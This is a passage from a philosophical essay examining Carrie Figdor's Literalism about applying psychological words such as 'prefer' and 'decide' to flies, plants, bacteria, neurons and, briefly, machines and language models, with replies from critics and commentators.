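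Scientists who study animals already run experiments of this kind. Crelier (2022), in *Attributing Psychological Predicates to Non-human Animals*, describes one on whether rats can replay past events in memory. The experimenters gave rats a series of 5 to 12 odours and rewarded them for choosing, for example, the second to last. A rat could do this by replaying the series, or by choosing the odour whose memory had faded by the usual amount. So the experimenters varied the intervals to make a rat that relied on fading choose the wrong odour. The rats still chose correctly more often than chance. The experiment distinguished replaying a series from something that merely looks like it, without assuming in advance which of the two rats do. So defenders of the Technical view can meet Figdor's demand for a principled line, at least for some words, though in this case the result favoured a literal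 reading.

Figdor raises a different problem for the other version of the Technical view, on which the words refer to a lesser property in nonhumans. She complains that its defenders describe this property mainly by what it lacks. They also need three scales to match: from full to weakened meanings, from full to weakened capacities, and from complex to simple things, with humans at the top of each. She thinks people expect the scales to match only because they treat their everyday associations with the words as essential to the capacities. A defender could avoid some of this by choosing a specific measure, such as how many options a creature can compare. Humans might score highest, but the defender would have discovered this rather than assumed it. Even then, a low score wouldn't show that the word refers to something else, just as "running" refers to the same activity in slow and fast runners.

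### Rivals missing from the list

Gardening advice lends some support to Machery's claim, in *What do plants and bacteria want?*, that most of the new uses merely extend existing senses. Schwitzgebel quotes "Ash trees prefer moist, well-draining soil" and mentions 22,000 Google hits for "trees prefer". Gardeners didn't need neuroscience to talk like this, and few of them think trees have minds. If "prefer" already had a sense that doesn't require a mind, neuroscientists could use the word without changing its reference, and we wouldn't expect them to put it in scare quotes.

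In her reply to the symposium, Figdor maintains that Literalism is still the better interpretation. She allows for behaviourism as long as it covers people too, so she could point out that the undemanding sense seems to apply to people, including babies who look longer at one display than another. In that sense, babies and neurons could both have preferences, and the word would refer to the same thing in both. But this would make Literalism much less surprising, since many of her critics would agree that neurons have preferences in the sense that ash trees do. It also reveals a problem with asking whether a word refers to "the same thing as in the human case", because if the word has several senses when applied to humans, there may be no single thing for it to match.

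One of the book's reviewers suggested a different rival, a full capacity that neighbours the human one but is distinct from it. Figdor's complaint about ranking humans at the top doesn't apply here. She could reply that neighbouring capacities can belong to one general kind, as human and mantis shrimp vision do. If humans turn out to prefer things in a distinctive way, she says, we could coin a new verb for it, as "pirouette" names a dancer's way of rotating. Her linguistic evidence gives this some support, because people tend to describe actions in general terms. In one study she cites, 59 of 64 people described a pictured action as "eating", although English has more specific verbs, such as "munching". But a preference for general verbs doesn't show whether what flies do and what people do belong to one kind.

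García Rodríguez rejects the comparison with gold in favour of what he calls the No-Core view. Every piece of gold has the same atomic number, but he thinks a psychological category needs no feature common to all its members. He lists eight features relevant to cognition, including flexible behaviour, conscious feeling and fitting a mathematical model. Humans have all eight. He credits fruit flies and neurons with three each, and plants and bacteria with only one for certain, but he counts them all as cognitive. He adds that what makes something gold was hidden until chemists found it, whereas we can often see from someone's blushing that they are ashamed.

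Figdor responded that she doesn't believe in such essences either, and that Literalism is compatible with the No-Core view. Her 2014 article supports this, since it describes human capacities as familiar prototypes of categories with other, equally real members. But she wondered whether García Rodríguez had brought back lesser properties by treating humans as the typical case. He answered that cucumbers are atypical fruits but not lesser ones. He now presents the No-Core view as a form of Literalism, so it no longer counts as a rival that she missed.

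Accepting it has drawbacks for Figdor, though. Without a shared core, scientists can't find one property that settles whether flies decide, as chemists did for gold. The view also makes it very easy for something to count as cognitive. If a single feature is enough, and fitting a mathematical model is one such feature, then Figdor's imaginary body of water qualifies. García Rodríguez would need to say which features matter most, or how many are enough.

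### Whether the concepts are changing

Figdor presents her opponents as continuing a long tradition of treating humans as the standard. Drayson sees little evidence that philosophers' main theories of mind ever did this. Functionalists define mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of, and are notorious for allowing that octopuses, Martians and even whole nations could have such states. Behaviourists identify mental states with behaviour, or dispositions to behave, without requiring the behaviour to be human. Even those who identify types of mental state with types of physical state can say that pain in dolphins is a different physical state from pain in humans, without making the human one special.

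If Drayson is right, scientists who discover that flies decide have found more decision-makers, but they needn't have changed the concept of deciding, just as finding gold in a new place doesn't change the concept of gold. Drayson thinks Figdor's real target is what the philosopher Ned Block called chauvinism, which is withholding psychological properties from things that have them. For example, a theory that requires believers to be able to state their beliefs would wrongly exclude babies. Block also warned against the opposite mistake, liberalism, which is ascribing psychological properties to things that lack them. Drayson complains that Figdor ignores this risk.

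But Drayson dismisses the tradition too quickly. Crelier lists several prominent philosophers who wouldn't credit animals with thoughts in the full sense. Michael Dummett allowed animals only "proto-thoughts", Stephen Stich spoke of "belief-like" states, and Donald Davidson regarded talk of animals' thoughts as a manner of speaking. These philosophers fit Figdor's description of those who model belief on humans, but they show only that some philosophers had human-centred theories. Her claim about conceptual change concerns the everyday words themselves, and her own linguistic evidence counts against it. If "prefer" never applied only to humans, neuroscientists didn't have to revise it before applying it to neurons.

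Figdor could give up the claim about conceptual change and keep Literalism, which, as Drayson notes, doesn't depend on it. Crelier takes a more cautious position of this sort, accepting a moderate literalism about animals but arguing that psychological concepts can change only within limits, because they must keep their core features. But without conceptual change, Figdor would lose her main answer to Bennett and Hacker's charge of rule-breaking, which is that the rules have changed.

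## Brain parts, moral status and machines

Bennett and Hacker object to neuroscientists' language, not their facts. They think that "the neuron prefers" and "the brain decides" have no clear sense, so an experiment has nothing to confirm. We learn to use "decide" of people and animals, and we apply it based on what they do. A woman who reads two menus and walks into one of the restaurants has decided where to eat. Her brain makes this possible, but a brain can't read a menu or walk through a door, so nothing it does could count as deciding. Bennett and Hacker call applying such words to the brain a mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes.

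Jim Hamlyn, a reader of Figdor's post on the evidence, defended them in the comments. He quoted their remark that "The point is not a factual one", and a passage in which Hacker imagines someone who breaks a leg and lies groaning. Hacker thinks it would be misleading to call the groans good evidence of pain, because that suggests better evidence might settle the matter. Hamlyn said the same about choosing. He thought that we explain what a choice is by giving examples, and that evidence plays no part in the explanation.

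The alleged fallacy can affect what scientists conclude. The neuroscientist Benjamin Libet found that the brain activity behind a voluntary movement starts before people are aware of an urge to move. He inferred that the brain initiates the act unconsciously, which seems to leave the person out. Wagstaff, the reader who gave the cinema example, cited Bennett and Hacker's discussion of Libet and replied that the person initiates the movement. Although the movement begins with brain activity, it doesn't follow that the brain initiates it.

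None of this counts against applying psychological words to flies, which are whole animals. Wagstaff had "no qualms" about saying that fruit flies choose, and he thought amoebae might too. Plants and bacteria are also whole organisms, but their behaviour may be too unlike ours. Smortchkova's review of *Pieces of Mind* reports that Bennett and Hacker make human behaviour the test for applying psychological words, and a vine does little that looks like human choosing. The objection applies fully to neurons, because they are parts.

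### What would count as evidence

Figdor replies that Bennett and Hacker concentrated on neuroscientists' popular writing and overlooked the mathematical models in the research literature. She agrees that the popular writing often uses psychological words loosely, but argues that the models give scientists new grounds for using them. She adds that Bennett and Hacker "explicitly agree" that this kind of evidence would show that brains make decisions, and only doubt that anyone will ever have it.

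Figdor began by saying that the models meet Bennett and Hacker's own standard. Hamlyn disputed this, quoting their statement that "we do not even know what would show that the brain has such attributes". Figdor answered that they are mistaken, because we do know. She was now rejecting the standard she had said the models meet. Rejecting it is the better course, since a new finding won't persuade people who think that no finding could bear on the question.

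Figdor needs to show that past usage doesn't settle which new uses make sense. A note in her 2014 article gives the example of "neuron". In the original Greek it referred to plant fibres, and people later extended it to natural fibres of every kind without talking nonsense. But this example is awkward for a Literalist, because the word's reference changed. Bennett and Hacker could agree that neuroscientists have given "prefer" a new use, and say that for this reason we learn nothing about preferring from their findings. That would turn the Nonsense view into a form of the Technical view.

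### Running and rotating

Figdor also denies that the mereological fallacy is a fallacy. Hamlyn asked whether she would say that a leg runs. She allowed that the meaning of "run" may rule this out, if only things with legs can run. But planets rotate, and so do the nuclei of the atoms inside them, an example she takes from the philosopher Elliott Sober. So a part can sometimes do what the whole does, and the question is whether "decide" is more like "run" or "rotate". Bennett and Hacker think it is like "run". Figdor thinks they believe this only because they have built human features into the concept.

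Hamlyn argued, without mentioning humans, that communication and intelligence come from competition between organisms. The parts of a single organism don't compete in this way, so he thought the words could apply only to whole organisms. Figdor couldn't see why facts about evolutionary competition should limit what a word refers to. She added that researchers already use the same theories for signals between and within organisms.

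Luke Roelofs, a reader sympathetic to Literalism, suggested in the comments on Figdor's *Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)* that psychological words might be "maximal". On this view, nothing counts as deciding if it is part of a larger thing that decides. Some ordinary words, such as "house", seem to work this way. A house without its porch would still be a house, but someone whose house has a porch doesn't own two houses. Figdor rejected the suggestion by pointing to rotation again, but that example shows only that "rotate" isn't maximal.

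### Explaining a mind by smaller minds

Even if it makes sense to say that neurons predict or decide, saying so might explain nothing. Suppose someone explains how we recognise faces by claiming that something in the brain recognises them. We would still need to know how it does that, and if the answer is that it contains a smaller recogniser, we still have no explanation. Philosophers call this inner agent a homunculus, or little man. In 1968 Jerry Fodor gave a farcical example, a little man in the head who ties our shoes by following a rulebook.

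Homuncular functionalism tries to stop this regress. As Figdor explains in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, its defenders place three conditions on an explanation of a mental capacity. The parts must do something different from the whole, their tasks must be simpler, and we must repeat the step until we reach parts that need no intelligence. We have then "discharged" the homunculi, in Dennett's term. For example, a face recogniser might contain parts that find edges, which contain parts that compare two patches of light, which contain cells that either fire or don't.

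The strategy also gives Dennett an answer to Bennett and Hacker. He says that when we apply a psychological word to a brain part, we credit the part with only a "hemi-demi-semi-proto-quasi-pseudo" version of what people do. Figdor can't accept this answer, because it is a Technical view, on which the words refer to a lesser property. If "predict" refers to the same capacity in a neuron as in a person, a neuron that predicts does what the whole person does, which homuncular functionalists rule out.

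She argues that scientists give such explanations all the time. A machine lifts boxes partly because a camshaft lifts parts inside its engine, and a piano string vibrates partly because its molecules do. Psychologists give such explanations too. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto intended their temporal-difference model to apply both to whole systems that learn and to the elements that make them up.

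Rotation, Figdor's favourite example, is not the best one here, because the physics is doubtful. She follows Sober in saying that planets rotate partly because their nuclei do, but a planet's rotation comes mostly from the motion of the material that formed it, and the spins of its nuclei point in all directions and largely cancel out. Sober's example of an organism that digests partly because the parasites inside it digest works better. The parasites' digestion helps explain how this organism gets its energy, but not what digestion is. Sober thinks homuncular explanations look empty because people slide from asking why a particular thing does something to asking what doing it consists in.

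Figdor accepts that we still need to know what deciding consists in. She says we understand rotation from watching tops and dancers, and from equations that help us tell what is rotating from what isn't, whether it is a planet or a nucleus. With deciding, we have our own experience, and the drift-diffusion model can serve the same purpose as the equations. A part that decides would then be no more mysterious than a nucleus that rotates, and we wouldn't have to replace its deciding with something stupider. She proposes that "parts of men can, in principle, do what men do". But she grants in the same paper that a model's fit to a new domain doesn't show that the words scientists use to interpret it have kept their meaning. The equations may therefore settle less about deciding than about rotating.

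Smortchkova agrees that we can explain a capacity by looking at a thing's parts without assuming that the parts have simpler capacities. She doubts that this is always enough, and gives colour as a counterexample. Physicists explain colour by the way objects reflect light, and learning that red things have red parts wouldn't help anyone understand red. Some mental capacities may need the same kind of explanation, so she would decide case by case. Figdor could object that colour is a property and not an activity. But some activities also can't be explained by parts that do the same thing. A crowd disperses because its members walk off in different directions, and no single member disperses. Figdor can accept this too, as long as she claims only that parts sometimes share the capacities of wholes and leaves it to scientists to find out when.

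When a fruit fly chooses, something builds up to a threshold, and the same happens in the brain cells that Groschner and colleagues linked to its choices. This similarity helps to explain why the mutant flies are slow. Pointing it out doesn't start a regress, since potassium channels explain what happens in the cells. But a homuncular functionalist could claim the same case. A cell doesn't compare two ends of a chamber or walk towards one of them, so it is doing something simpler than the fly, and a channel does something simpler still. Figdor's description is better only if deciding consists mostly of accumulating up to a threshold.

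### Minds in pieces

Many people will still find it absurd that a cell could decide. In a commentary that Figdor describes as "mainly supportive", Schwitzgebel attributes this reaction to the assumption that mental properties always occur together. On that assumption, everything is either like a dog, which has experiences, preferences, simple plans and a sense of where its body ends, or like a stone, which has none of these.

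In *Against the mind package view of minds*, Schwitzgebel points out that a fetus develops gradually and that animals range from jellyfish to dogs without an obvious break, so it is hard to say where the whole package first appears. This argument against the package is weaker than it looks, because the items in the package might all emerge gradually together. Schwitzgebel had himself observed in *Do Neurons Literally Have Preferences?* that common sense can tolerate a grey area between things with minds and things without them.

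Schwitzgebel's other argument is more persuasive. Scientists who study bacteria, plants and social groups seem to need words such as "memory", "signalling" and "decision". It doesn't follow that they will also find it useful to talk about these things' feelings, and there is no general reason why something that merits one psychological word should merit the rest. This removes an obstacle to Figdor's view but doesn't show that it is true. Schwitzgebel says only that if she is right about the science, we have practical grounds for counting many kinds of things as having preferences and making decisions, because this better reflects how much we have in common with worms and bacteria.

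### Moral status

If preferences and feelings can occur separately, it matters which of them gives a being moral status, a claim on us to consider its interests for its own sake. Figdor notes in *Non-Anthropocentric Psychology and the Grounds of Moral Status*, a 2018 conference paper, that philosophers have traditionally based full moral status on cognition and not just on the ability to feel pain. On this view, humans rank highest because of how well they think. That ranking looks less secure if much of what we call thinking also occurs in other organisms.

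In chapter 9 of *Pieces of Mind*, Figdor says she thinks people can, in the short term, go on basing their special status on features specific to humans and keep the social distinctions they already draw. She expects this defence to weaken eventually as people adjust to the science. She suggests that psychological continuity with other living things may be a fourth humiliation for humankind, after those usually credited to Copernicus, Darwin and Freud.

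Smortchkova found this answer "a bit underwhelming". She says that a claim about what words refer to may have no immediate moral consequences, but Figdor also holds Anti-Exceptionalism. If other organisms really have these capacities, she argues, the case for raising their moral status is arguably stronger already. Smortchkova is right, at least for anyone who bases moral status on cognition. Someone who bases it on feeling could accept that flies decide without changing their view of flies' moral status. The literal reading is most awkward for people who think we should satisfy preferences wherever they occur, because they would have to say whether a neuron's preferences count.

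Figdor has since become less conciliatory. In *The Psychological Speciesism of Humanism*, she criticises philosophers who rank all humans above all other animals because of their supposedly superior cognitive abilities. Some also present this view, humanism, as the strongest position from which to fight racism and sexism. Figdor argues that it is a form of speciesism and resembles the usual justifications for discriminating against other humans. Her argument relies partly on discoveries of advanced cognition in other species, so it doesn't obviously extend to flies, let alone neurons.

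### Machines

Figdor has said little about machines. In a footnote to her 2014 article, she says that Anti-Exceptionalism is "open in principle" to artificial cases. In 2018, she wrote that the current restriction to biology is "empirical, not conceptual or logical", and that it may well be temporary given advances in artificial intelligence.

Figdor was more guarded with Wagstaff, who had brought up memristors. The resistance of these electronic components depends on the current that has already passed through them, and engineers can use them to imitate an amoeba that anticipates regular cold spells. Wagstaff thought the amoeba might be choosing but the memristor couldn't be. Figdor replied that she hadn't argued that memristors or other devices have mental states, and she would consider non-living cases in future work.

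Her closest later statement is *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About Cognition?* (Figdor 2023), which distinguishes three rival ways of thinking about cognition. One centres on humans, one is "cybernetic" and has roots in cognitive science and artificial intelligence, and one treats cognition as a trait of evolved organisms. She regards each as the basis of a valid research programme and leaves open how they will turn out to be related. The paper therefore doesn't settle whether "decides" refers to the same thing in a machine as in an animal.

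Nobody seems to have published work applying Literalism to language models, the systems behind chatbots. Two recent works on psychological words for these systems don't discuss Figdor. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, suggests that "belief" and "desire" are relatively "shallow" concepts, which we apply because of stable patterns of behaviour, whatever mechanism produces them. Language models might therefore have belief-like states to some degree, while a "deep" state such as nausea depends on particular bodily processes that they lack. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, focus more on how comparisons with humans affect research. By their measure, 48% of abstracts about language models in December 2024 had at least one sentence that treated a system as humanlike, up from just over 40% in January 2023. They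 think the assumptions behind such language can narrow the questions researchers ask, but they don't want to ban the language itself.
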